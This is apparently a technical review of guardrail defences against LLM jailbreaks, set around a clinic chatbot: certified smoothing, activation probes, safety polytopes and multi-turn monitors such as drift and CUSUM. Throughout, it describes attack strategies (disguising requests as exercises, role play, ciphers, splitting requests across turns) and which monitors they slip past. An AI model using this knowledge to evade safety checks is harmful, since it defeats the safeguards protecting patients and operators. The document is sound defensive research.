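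Hase and colleagues propose adding the noise to the vectors that represent tokens inside the language model and taking a vote on each of the first 20 tokens of the reply. A low noise level reduced the success rate of the fluent prompts to 50 percent and left the preference score almost unchanged at 60.5. A higher level reduced the success rate to 30.4 percent and the preference score to 50.3. The trade-off is clearly better than SmoothLLM's, but the method has no certificate.

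### A certificate for replaced words

Chen and colleagues give a certificate that makes no assumption about how fragile an attack is. It applies to a check that runs a harmfulness detector on randomly altered copies of the prompt. To make each copy, the check masks each token with probability β, and a second model fills the gaps. Let g(x) be the share of copies of the prompt x that the detector flags. The check blocks x if g(x) reaches a threshold τ.

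Suppose an attacker replaces d tokens of x to make a new prompt x′. With probability βᵈ, the mask hides all d positions, and the copies of x and x′ are then identical. At worst, the detector flags none of the other copies of x′. Those other copies make up a share of 1 − βᵈ, so

g(x′) ≥ g(x) − (1 − βᵈ)

The certificate holds as long as the right-hand side is at least τ. Suppose β is 0.25 and the detector flags 99 percent of the copies of a harmful request. After one replacement, it is guaranteed to flag at least 24 percent of copies. The guarantee falls to 5.25 percent after two replacements and 0.56 percent after three, and there is none after four. An ordinary majority vote, with τ at 0.5, could not certify even one replacement.

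Chen and colleagues therefore set τ at 0.000046, so the check blocks a prompt if about one copy in 22,000 looks harmful. With this threshold and β at 0.1, a detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.00 tokens on 50 AdvBench requests. A related method, which swaps tokens for random ones instead of masking them, reached 2.02. When they recalculated the radius with τ at 0.1 for six combinations of detector and method, it fell to zero.

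Such a low threshold leaves little room for error on permitted texts. Chen and colleagues chose it by making 100,000 altered copies of each of a set of harmless prompts. If the detector flags none of a prompt's copies, its true flagging rate for that prompt is below 0.000046 with 99 percent confidence. They note that they had no separate set of harmless prompts to confirm the result. A clinic would also need tens of thousands of copies of every message to tell whether the flagged share was above the threshold. The researchers used a million copies per harmful prompt, and their full set of certificates took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors.

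The certificate covers only replaced tokens, not inserted or deleted ones. A complete rewrite into a nursing exercise would also change far more than two tokens.

A much larger radius would not necessarily be better. Chen and colleagues define K as the smallest number of tokens whose information someone must remove to make a request harmless. A check that judged meaning correctly could have a radius of at most K − 1, because some change to K tokens makes the request acceptable. Their hand estimates of this limit for the 50 requests averaged 2.12, barely above the certified 2.02. In the clinic, replacing "starting dose" with "side effects" turns a forbidden question into a permitted one, so a certificate for two replacements would be too wide.

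In the same paper, the average radius rose to 2.76, above the estimated limit, when GPT-4o filled in the masked words. GPT-4o could apparently reconstruct a harmful request from its context even after the words that made it harmful were gone.

A newer certificate, by Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, also covers word substitutions. It alters copies by swapping in synonyms and discards those whose meaning seems to have drifted. In a choice between two labels, it holds if the winning label's share of copies exceeds 0.5 by more than γΔ. Here Δ is the probability that a random selection of s words out of n includes at least one of the d words the attacker changed:

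Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, expresses how stable the meaning is when the method fills in the other words. For a 20-word text with two changed words, Δ is 0.76 if the copies keep ten original words and 0.19 if they keep two. With γ at 1, the condition can never be met in the first case and requires a share of about 0.69 in the second. A smaller γ makes the condition easier to meet, so the certificate's reliability depends on the evidence for the value of γ.

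CluCERT also counts changed words on a shortened version of the input, after a language model has removed the words it classifies as unimportant. An attacker edits the original text, where one change might affect which words the model removes. A radius of three on the shortened text therefore does not automatically guarantee robustness to any three changes to a patient's message.

### An audit with fluent attacks

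In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues tested several of these defences on attacks outside their stated conditions. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from more than 40 public sources, that used role play, invented personas, hypothetical scenarios and similar framing. They sent these to six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, first without a defence and then with each of five defences for single prompts. (A sixth defence, a conversation monitor, faced a different set of attacks.)

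Two of the five defences are further kinds of smoothing. Self-denoised smoothing masks 30 percent of the tokens, has the same model fill them in, and takes a vote over seven copies. Semantic smoothing takes a vote over paraphrases, summaries and similar rewrites. The table shows attack success rates in percent for all six models together and for the two that were vulnerable without a defence.

| Defence | Mean of six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Models worse than undefended |
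|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.33 | 24 | 56 | – |
| SmoothLLM | 15.17 | 38 | 49 | 2 |
| Erase-and-Check | 13.16 | 20 | 43 | 3 |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 10.66 | 36 | 28 | 1 |
| Semantic smoothing | 16.00 | 32 | 62.5 | 3 |
| Perplexity filter | 11.53 | 11 | 52 | 2 |

The best defence lowered the mean by only 2.67 percentage points, and 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence did worse than the same model with no defence. The choice of model mattered much more. Without any defence, the other four models refused all 100 prompts.

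Pratap and colleagues wrote down in advance how each defence should fail if its assumption didn't hold. They expected that erasing more of a prompt would make no difference, because a role-play scenario isn't a harmful request followed by removable text. The success rate was indeed 13.16 percent whether Erase-and-Check removed up to 10, 30 or 50 percent of the tokens. They also expected self-denoised smoothing to rebuild the attack, since the most natural way to fill the gaps in a persona prompt is to restore the persona.

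The Erase-and-Check result is ambiguous. The audit reports 91 successful attacks among records in which every shortened version was labeled "unsafe". If that label means the filter flagged those versions, the original algorithm would have blocked all 91 attacks. Either the audit's implementation differs from the original algorithm, or the label means something else.

The perplexity filter gives some idea of how much of the variation is noise. In the original study of such filters, nearly 90 percent of strings from the GCG attack had a perplexity above 1,000. The audit's jailbreaks were fluent and lacked this high perplexity, and the filter's perplexity test flagged none of the 3,000 records across five threshold settings. Yet the mean success rate was 1.8 points lower than with no defence. If the filter did nothing, this difference must come from chance variation in the models' replies or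 the judge's labels.

That reading is only partly right. A separate rule based on token ratios filtered 803 of the 3,000 records, so some of the reduction could be a real effect of that rule. However, the success rate on Google's Gemma 4 rose from 0 to 5 percent with the perplexity filter in place. A filter that only blocks prompts cannot make a model answer one it would otherwise refuse, so the rise must have another cause, most likely chance variation.

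The same reasoning applies to Erase-and-Check, which also only blocks. With it in place, the success rate on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0 to 11 percent. The two blocking defences account for five of the 11 combinations that did worse, so the count of 11 overstates how often a defence did harm. The smoothing methods, by contrast, send altered prompts to the model and could turn a refusal into an answer.

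Chance could also explain most of the changes in the means. If each reply is treated as an independent draw at the undefended rates, the means of two runs without any defence would differ by up to about 3 points 95 percent of the time. All five changes are smaller than that. This calculation is rough and probably overstates the variation due to chance, because every run used the same prompts, but it gives little reason to rank the defences by their means.

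Some results for individual models are firmer. Granite's rate fell from 56 to 28 percent under self-denoised smoothing, a drop too large to put down to chance. The 14-point increase for Phi-4 under SmoothLLM, which Pratap and colleagues present as harm caused by the defence, is weaker evidence. Their p-value of about 0.03 is not corrected for the 30 comparisons they made, and Phi-4's rate moved almost as much, by 13 points, under the perplexity filter.

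The attackers in this audit used prompts already in circulation and didn't know which defence they faced. An adaptive attacker who knew the defence could only do better. The audit didn't measure how many permitted requests each defence blocks. The statistical problems don't change its main conclusion, because none of the five defences came close to stopping fluent attacks on both of the vulnerable models.

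### When the meaning carries the attack

Each of these certificates extends a decision about one text to neighbouring texts, which may be those with nearby vectors, added tokens or replaced words. The disguised nursing exercise is a new text with its own meaning, so there is no reason to expect it to be in a small neighbourhood of the plain request.

Enlarging the neighbourhood doesn't solve this. In the worked example, the disguised request is 0.681 away from the plain one, while the legitimate question is only 0.522 away. Any radius around the plain request that includes the disguised version also includes the legitimate question, so a certificate of that size would guarantee over-refusal. Changing the threshold or w can't help, because these distances depend only on the encoder.

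A certificate is still useful if the filter correctly flags the disguised request. Suppose the clinic's filter flags the nursing exercise as a request for a personal dose. Erase-and-Check then guarantees that the attacker can't get the exercise past the filter by appending up to d tokens, even if a program chooses them. The attacker would have to find another disguise, and the guarantee doesn't cover whether the filter would flag that one.

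The margin guarantee also holds when the filter wrongly allows a disguised request. In the worked example, the disguised request scored −0.128, which gives it a radius of 0.113. The filter is therefore certain to allow every rewording within that distance, and the proof is as valid as the one for the plain request.

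## Checks that read the model's internal activations

An encoder places the disguised nursing exercise far from the plain request for a dose. But to answer the exercise, the model has to identify the drug, the patient and the quantity. Its activations may contain some trace of this, so a check that reads them might detect a request that the wording hides.

The argument is most convincing for encoded text. Ciphers got past most of the guardrails that Bassani and Sanchez tested, but a model that can answer an encoded request must have decoded it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which activation probes defended against ciphers better than language models did. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), an activation probe had an AUC of 0.993 on difficult cases of prompt injection, compared with 0.709 for a separate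 text classifier. The classifier was an off-the-shelf product, so part of the gap may come from its training.

A clinic can build such a check only if it hosts the model itself. The check then adds almost no computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guardrail model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

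### Building a probe

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer receives one vector per token and passes updated vectors to the next. A 400-token letter therefore produces 16,000 vectors in a 40-layer model, which a probe has to turn into a score.

The developer first chooses which layers to read. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind use one layer halfway through Gemini. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic join the vectors from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long vector per token. In their tests, about 1.4 percent of attacks succeeded against this probe, and probes that read fewer layers did worse.

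The check then pools the token scores into a single score for the text. Suppose a probe gives −1 to each of 380 ordinary tokens in a referral letter and +6 to each of the 20 tokens in a hidden instruction. The average is −0.65, so a check with a threshold of 0 allows the letter. If the check instead uses the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens, the score is 6 and it blocks the letter.

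Kramár and colleagues saw this difference when they placed harmful requests inside very long prompts made of computer code. A probe that averaged all tokens missed 99 percent of the requests, and one that learned how much weight to give each token missed 88 percent. A probe that took the highest weighted average over ten neighbouring tokens missed only 3 percent. Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on longer texts, because they contain more harmless passages that could score high. Two variants that relied on single high-scoring tokens flagged 44 and 82 percent of harmless long prompts.

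The developer then fits the direction, usually by logistic regression on labelled examples, as with embeddings. A probe that runs while the model is writing needs an adjustment, because each label covers a whole exchange. If a reply explains side effects for 200 tokens and then states a dose, its label is "violation", and ordinary training would push the probe to score the harmless opening as a violation too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token position t by

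wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zₛ/τ)

where zₜ is the probe's score at that position, the sum runs over all positions s, and τ is 1. Scores of −3, −1 and 2 get weights of 0.006, 0.047 and 0.947. Training then concentrates on the passage that already looks harmful and mostly ignores the opening. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm.

Smoothing the score over time prevents one odd token from stopping a reply. During training, zₜ is the average over the latest 16 tokens, so a token at +8 that follows fifteen at −2 gives −1.375. In use, the probe keeps a running average instead:

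Eₜ = αzₜ + (1 − α)Eₜ₋₁

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old scores fade. This version stores only one number. Smoothing and weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and using both lowered it most.

Finally, the developer sets a threshold. Cunningham and colleagues choose one that refuses 0.1 percent of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted error, with a weight of 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless question about computer security. These thresholds can transfer to new data as badly as those of embedding checks. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe whose threshold was set to block 1 percent of a general collection of instructions blocked 26 percent of the harmless prompts in a benchmark.

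### When the model changes

An embedding check with a frozen encoder gives the same scores after a clinic changes its language model, but a probe may not. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, then updated the models without changing the probes. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1 to 3 percent of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54 percent. Probes for personal information degraded most, which matters to anyone protecting medical records.

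Retraining the probes recovered most of the loss, so the models still represented the distinction, but in a different direction. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) confirms the contrast between quantization and fine-tuning. It also tests probes that use activations expressed relative to a set of anchors. On one model, the best type of these probes lost only 0.1 to 1.2 points on average.

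A check can stop working as intended even if its AUC stays stable. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts and then replaced the models with newer releases. In the worst case the false positive rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, yet the AUC changed by at most 0.0058 across the 18 main comparisons. An update that raises every score equally pushes harmless texts over the threshold but leaves their ranking intact, so the AUC, which measures only ranking, doesn't change. At the worst-case rates, a clinic with 1,000 permitted messages would see false alarms rise from about 10 to about 151.

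Duan recommends learning a map from the new activations back to the old ones, which needs no labels and repaired all 111 failing cases in a targeted test. In Shire and Kim's tests, such maps preserved the AUC but often left the false positive rate above or below its target by a factor of more than 1.5. Choosing a new threshold from stored harmless prompts restored the rate without new labels, as long as nobody had tampered with the prompts. A clinic that learned a map would probably still need to choose a new threshold.

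### A safe region with several sides

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, replace the single flat boundary of a linear probe with several. Their method, SafetyPolytope (SaP), encloses the safe activations in a polytope, a region with flat sides. A text counts as safe if

φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ for every plane k

Here f is a list of features that the method computes from one layer's activations, φₖ is the direction of plane k, and ξₖ is the limit in that direction.

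Training requires only the labels "safe" and "unsafe". The loss penalises a safe text for every plane it crosses or comes too close to, but an unsafe text only has to cross the one plane assigned to it, so different planes can specialise. After training, one plane responded most strongly to descriptions of kidnapping and another to bullying, although the labels didn't include these categories. Performance stopped improving at roughly 20 to 30 planes, and many planes were rarely used.

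A component called the concept encoder computes the features by combining the activations linearly and setting negative results to zero. It learns to keep most features inactive, so each one tends to represent fewer ideas. On the open model Ministral 8B, the average attack success rate was 51.5 percent without the encoder and 1.7 percent with it.

SaP can also intervene while the model writes. If the activations h₀ fall outside the region, it looks for the smallest change that brings them back:

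minimise ‖h − h₀‖₁ subject to φₖ · f(h) ≤ ξₖ for every k

‖h − h₀‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes in all entries. Suppose the features were simply the activations, with two entries, and two planes capped each entry at 1. SaP would move (0.4, 1.5) to (0.4, 1), and the model would use the altered activations to choose its next token. In practice, SaP takes only a few steps of an approximate search, so the result may still lie outside the limits set by the planes.

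Chen and colleagues trained SaP on the three most effective attacks against each model and tested it on nine. The average attack success rate fell from 12.92 to 0.26 percent on Llama 2 7B, from 55.77 to 3.25 on Ministral 8B, and from 27.57 to 11.81 on Qwen2 1.5B. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, hardly changed.

Under many attacks, especially with Ministral, steering produced incoherent text rather than a polite refusal. Such text can count as a successful defence in these figures, but it would leave a patient without the referral that the clinic's rules call for.

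When a comparison method used the same region only to reject requests, Ministral's MMLU score dropped from 63.4 to 28.5 percent. More than half of the exam questions that the model could answer must therefore have fallen outside the region. Steering apparently did little harm to the model's answers to these questions, but a clinic that used the region as a filter would have had a serious over-refusal problem.

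Chen and colleagues also tested an ordinary neural network of similar size to SaP. It classified the test texts more accurately than SaP on all three models, but defended the models less well when used for steering.

### What probes learn from their examples

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven open models, using up to 500 texts from each dataset. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on new texts from the same datasets. The paper reports that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar datasets, but this range combines results for harmful and harmless text. The probes mostly classified unfamiliar text as harmless, so accuracy fell by 56 to 99 points on two collections of harmful requests, where some probes detected almost none of the requests, and by only 4 to 21 points on a collection of harmless instructions.

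A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases was usually more than 95 percent accurate on the familiar data, so high accuracy on that data doesn't show that a probe responds to harm. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in requests with harmless content while keeping their grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. The probes wrongly flagged between 63 and 92 percent of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o rephrased these in a different style, the probes correctly passed 83 to 100 percent of them.

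The probes also flagged 40 to 80 percent of the harmless questions in XSTest that contain alarming words. Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn trigger words and instruction patterns (the typical phrasing of harmful requests). Changing the layer or the type of classifier made little difference.

The bread test is strong evidence, because only the form of the request was left for the probes to react to. The rephrasing test is weaker, because these probes passed most unfamiliar text and might have passed rephrased harmful requests just as often. The study also measures accuracy at a fixed threshold, which can fall sharply even if harmful texts still tend to score higher than harmless ones.

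When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a text was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5 percent of the time on every dataset tested. The probe had therefore failed to extract information that was available to the model.

### Asking the model to classify first

*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) adds a 29-token instruction after the user's message, telling the model to start its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. A probe reads the activations at the end of the instruction, where the model is preparing that classification. The system then discards the instruction and continues from the original message, so the answer to the user is unaffected.

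They tested probes on 13 benchmarks, each time using probes trained without the benchmark being tested. Nine of the benchmarks contained malicious texts, which they ranked against a shared pool of harmless texts. The table shows the average results for those nine.

| Model | AUC, no instruction | AUC, with instruction | Recall at 1% false positives, no instruction | Recall at 1% false positives, with instruction |
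|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 0.94 | 31% | 51% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.92 | 0.95 | 18% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.94 | 0.95 | 30% | 35% |

The improvement in AUC came from asking for a classification, whatever the labels meant. On Llama, the meaningless labels "A" and "B" raised the AUC by 3.6 points, compared with 3.8 for the real labels, and an irrelevant fact lowered it by 0.1. The real labels did matter at the strict threshold, where recall on Llama with "A" and "B" was 8 points lower than with no instruction.

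Even without the instruction, these probes sometimes transferred much better than those in *False Sense of Security*. On AdvBench, David and Fomin's Llama probe caught 78 percent of requests at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The two Llama probes of the same size that Wang and colleagues tested caught 15 and 42 percent. The most likely reason is that David and Fomin trained on 12 datasets at a time instead of two.

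The advantage nearly disappeared on HarmBench, where recall was 24 percent, compared with 8 and 29 percent. However, the probe that reached 29 percent also flagged 14 percent of unfamiliar harmless instructions. More varied training seems to reduce the problem that Wang and colleagues found, but not eliminate it. David and Fomin don't claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself. Much of their harmless pool is general chat, which is easier to distinguish from an attack about a drug than a permitted question about the same drug would be.

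### Google's probes for Gemini

Google has used the work of Kramár and colleagues to add probes to versions of Gemini that the public uses. Their study looks at requests for help with cyberattacks, where harmless and harmful questions share a vocabulary, as they do in a clinic. The training set had only 1,969 attacks and 1,206 harmless prompts. The researchers trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data.

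The table compares a simple probe that averages all tokens, the selected probe, and Gemini 2.5 Flash as an LLM judge. The selected probe passes each vector through a small neural network and takes the highest weighted average over ten tokens.

| Error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
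| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Published jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as narratives missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The requests in the last row are the most similar to the disguised nursing exercise. The probe, which reads the activations of the model that will answer, did not detect them reliably and missed twice as many as the judge. The probe did better than the judge on published jailbreaks, so neither check is stronger in every case.

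Kramár and colleagues therefore combine the two checks in a cascade with two thresholds. Sending about 8 percent of prompts to the judge gave a lower weighted error than either check alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers with enough access have defeated activation monitors too.

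### Anthropic's combination of a probe and a classifier

Constitutional Classifiers++ protects Claude against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is named after a "constitution", a set of written rules from which Anthropic generates synthetic training conversations. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on about a quarter of these conversations and found that using more didn't help. Graded labels from a larger classifier worked about as well as plain ones.

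They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. None of these people had contributed to the classifiers' training data. With every check set to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, the probe performed almost as well as an external classifier fine-tuned from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaging the two scores worked much better than using either one alone, whereas averaging the scores of two external classifiers helped only modestly.

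Cunningham and colleagues think this is because the probe and the external classifier make more independent errors than the two external classifiers do. They infer this because the probe and the external classifier ranked jailbreak attempts less similarly than the two external classifiers did. The combination's lower attack success rate is more direct evidence, because a correlation between scores doesn't give the share of attacks that both checks miss. The researchers chose the combination's weights on the test data, but equal weights did nearly as well.

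In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and passes about 5.5 percent to the external classifier. The score for those exchanges is

z = 0.55 z(probe) + 0.45 z(classifier)

Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025, without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05 percent of queries. It used 3.5 percent as much computing as Anthropic's reconstruction of its previous system, which had separate classifiers for prompts and replies.

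Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts to break the new system in about 1,736 hours, with rewards of up to $35,000. They found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. No attack got answers to all eight in that much detail.

The previous system had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, so the rate fell from 0.019 to 0.005 per thousand. This drop is uncertain because there was only one success against the new system. If both systems had the same underlying rate and the attempts were independent, a result at least this favourable to the new system would occur about 15 percent of the time. Anthropic also replaced half of the target questions and changed the rewards between the two campaigns.

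The refusal rate is low partly because few people ask Claude about nerve agents, whereas a clinic's patients often ask about medicines. Anthropic's probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. Google's selected probe flagged harmless security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary prompts.

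## Checks that follow a whole conversation

Most of the checks described so far score one text at a time, so an attacker can try to split a forbidden request into messages that are each permitted. On the clinic's website, a patient might ask which strengths metformin tablets come in, then how doctors usually begin treatment, then how kidney results affect that choice, and finally, "So how many would that be for me tonight?" The first three questions are general and the last names neither a drug nor a quantity, but together they amount to a request for a personal dose.

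*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines this kind of failure by three conditions: the conversation as a whole breaks a rule, every exchange scores below the threshold by itself, and some score that also uses the earlier exchanges exceeds its own threshold. The definition also covers privacy failures. For example, an assistant might reveal a patient's town, employer and appointment day in separate replies, none of which identifies the patient alone.

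False alarms also add up over a conversation, as they do over Erase-and-Check's shortened prompts. If a check wrongly flags 5 percent of legitimate messages and its errors are independent, it would interrupt about 40 percent of legitimate ten-message conversations.

### Scoring the accumulated history

The simplest remedy is to join the user's messages so far into one text and embed the result. Qiu and Li tried this with their prototype check on TomGibbs, a dataset in which attackers replace words with code words and spread the instructions over several messages. The check blocked a conversation if it flagged the input at any step.

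| Text scored at each step | Accuracy | Violations missed | Permitted conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message only | 77.2% | 6.3% | 51.2% |
| All user messages so far | 89.3% | 4.2% | 22.0% |

Both kinds of error fell, but the check still blocked more than a fifth of the permitted conversations. That is twice its false positive rate on the same requests written as single prompts, perhaps because it had several chances to raise a false alarm in each conversation. Logistic regression on the same embeddings blocked every conversation, with or without the history. Its threshold had been set using complete prompts and evidently didn't suit fragments.

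A growing conversation history also causes the same problems as any long text. Averaging dilutes the latest message, and the encoder's length limit may cut that message off.

### The conversation as a path

A defender can instead embed each message separately and treat the conversation as a path through embedding space. The distance between consecutive points is the step length, and the distance from the first point to the last is the displacement. Drift measures how far the conversation has moved from an earlier reference point.

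One way to check a whole conversation is to measure how far it drifts from the opening message. Mishra and colleagues tested this on 240 conversations of eight user messages each, half harmful and half harmless, matched by topic. Drift distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.553, where 0.5 is chance. At a threshold meant to catch 90 percent of attacks, the check also flagged two-thirds of the harmless conversations.

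The overall figure combines very different results for different types of conversation. The AUC was 0.992 for requests split into fragments and 1.000 for conversations that gradually wore down the model's refusals. For conversations that collected personal details piece by piece, it was 0, meaning every harmless conversation in that group drifted further than every harmful one. The researchers generated all the conversations from templates, and drift probably depended on how each template was written.

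Li and colleagues use a moving reference point in HoloAegis. They keep two running averages of the message embeddings, a fast one that follows recent messages closely and a slow one that retains more of the past. A standard way to update such an average is

sₜ = [(1 − α)sₜ₋₁ + αvₜ] / ‖(1 − α)sₜ₋₁ + αvₜ‖

where vₜ is the latest embedding and α is larger for the fast average. The division restores the average to length 1. The drift score is then

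Dₜ = 1 − s(fast) · s(slow)

and the check raises an alarm when Dₜ exceeds a threshold. The table follows an invented path of four messages, with α at 0.5 for the fast average and 0.1 for the slow one.

| Message | Embedding | Fast average | Slow average | Drift score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.95, 0.32) | (1.00, 0.06) | 0.034 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.81, 0.58) | (0.99, 0.14) | 0.115 |
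| 4 | (0, 1) | (0.46, 0.89) | (0.97, 0.25) | 0.340 |

If the conversation then stayed at (0, 1), the score would peak at the sixth message and fall as the slow average caught up. The formula therefore detects a recent change of subject, whatever the new subject is.

Li and colleagues fed this comparison into a small classifier and tested it on 496 conversations. It had an AUC of 0.730, compared with 0.656 for the last message alone and 0.684 for a single running average. The 95 percent interval for the two averages (0.647 to 0.810) overlaps considerably with the interval for the last message (0.562 to 0.737). They call the result promising rather than decisive, which seems right. An average over the last three messages did slightly worse than the last message alone, so adding history doesn't always help.

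### Early warning from the shape of the path

PsychoPass uses more of the path's geometry. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, embed the user's messages and the model's replies and compute these features, among others:

- path length L, the sum of all the steps;
- displacement D;
- directness, D/L, which is close to 1 for a straight path and 0 for one that ends where it began;
- the average step and how much the steps vary;
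- circularity, which measures how much the distance from the path's centre varies.

The invented path above has L = 1.55 and D = 1.41, so its directness is 0.91. Other features describe timing, such as the longest run over which one entry of the embedding never rises.

The data consist of 7,525 automated attacks on four models. Each attack escalated a request over at most eight turns, and about 70 percent succeeded. The classifier separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUC of 0.991. Almost all of this performance came from conversation length, because failed attacks always used all eight turns, while successful ones took 3.3 on average. Removing the number of turns from the classifier's inputs did not change the result, since path length gave it nearly the same information.

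Ozmen and Majumdar then kept only the 2,926 attacks with at least six turns and cut each to its first six. The AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. With only the first two turns, logistic regression still reached 0.61, while the guardrail model Llama Guard 4 scored 0.49, about the level of chance. An encoder that used only weighted word counts did about as well as a large embedding model.

So there is an early signal, but it is weak and comes from an unusual sample. Most successful attacks were over before the sixth turn, and by the study's own figures only about 12 percent of them remained in this test. The comparison with Llama Guard is also hard to interpret, because a guardrail that correctly flagged every attack would score at chance on this task, though Llama Guard in fact flagged few. A more serious problem for a clinic is that the data include no harmless conversations. PsychoPass estimates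 whether an attack will work, so these results don't show whether it can tell an attacker from a patient.

### Adding up weak evidence

Statisticians have a standard method for detecting a change from a series of weak signals. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ), starting from G₀ = 0

The check raises an alarm when Gₜ reaches a threshold h. The increment ℓₜ is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the latest message's score in an attack to its probability in an ordinary conversation. A score twice as likely in an attack adds about 0.7.

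Suppose the alarm threshold h is 2. Three messages that each add 0.7 bring the total to 2.1 and trigger an alarm, although none would do so alone. In a harmless conversation with increments of 0.7, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.7, the total goes from 0.7 to 0.2, then to 0 instead of −0.3, then back to 0.7. Without this reset, a long innocent opening could push the total so low that a later attack would not trigger an alarm.

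CUSUM's worst-case detection delay is close to the shortest possible for a given rate of false alarms. This holds only if the increments average below zero in ordinary conversations and above zero once an attack begins. If a request is split across messages that each score as ordinary, the running total keeps returning to zero.

Pratap and colleagues tested a CUSUM monitor in the same audit that covered smoothing and Erase-and-Check. They ran 6,000 conversations in which the attacker split a request over four turns, and the attack succeeded in 42.1 percent of them. It succeeded in 75.7 percent of the conversations with DeepSeek-R1, which had refused every single-prompt attack when undefended. They did not run the same conversations without the monitor, so the results don't show how much the monitor helped.

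The monitor flagged 306 of the 2,526 successful attacks, or 12.1 percent. It also flagged 523 of the other 3,474 conversations, or 15.1 percent, which Pratap and colleagues count as false alarms on clean conversations. That label is doubtful, because these conversations appear to be failed attacks. An alarm on a failed attack may be correct, and it may be the reason the attack failed if the monitor halted the conversation. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) points out that datasets differ on whether a positive case is any attempted jailbreak or only a successful one. If all 6,000 conversations are counted as attacks, every alarm was correct, but the monitor still flagged only 13.8 percent of them.

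Pratap and colleagues blame the missing upward push, which is consistent with the low alarm rate. However, the scores came from a keyword list in half the conversations and a language model in the other half, and they report only the combined result. Polite wording easily evades a keyword list. The audit therefore provides little evidence about how CUSUM would perform with embedding scores.

CUSUM can work when the scores do rise. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calculates each increment from a language model's activations, subtracting the average for harmless conversations. When the total is borderline, a small network simulates three more turns under both hostile and harmless continuations and raises an alarm if the two outcomes differ enough. On three datasets, the alarm came on average 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model first gave a harmful reply. On the largest dataset,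 the system caught 88.7 percent of attacks and flagged 7.9 percent of harmless conversations.

Without CUSUM, the same system caught 93.8 percent of attacks and warned earlier, but it flagged 13.8 percent of harmless conversations. The running sum therefore reduced false alarms, but it delayed warnings somewhat and caused the system to miss more attacks.

### A threshold with a statistical guarantee

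*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) sets the threshold to halt a stated share γ of attacks before they succeed. The defender collects n attack conversations, labels the turn at which each one succeeds, and picks the least strict threshold that halts at least (n + 1)γ of them before that turn. A new attack then has a probability of at least γ of being halted in time. With 60 attacks and γ at 0.9, the threshold must halt at least 55. With only 15 attacks and γ at 0.95, it would have to halt at least 15.2, more than the defender has, so the rule blocks every conversation from the start.

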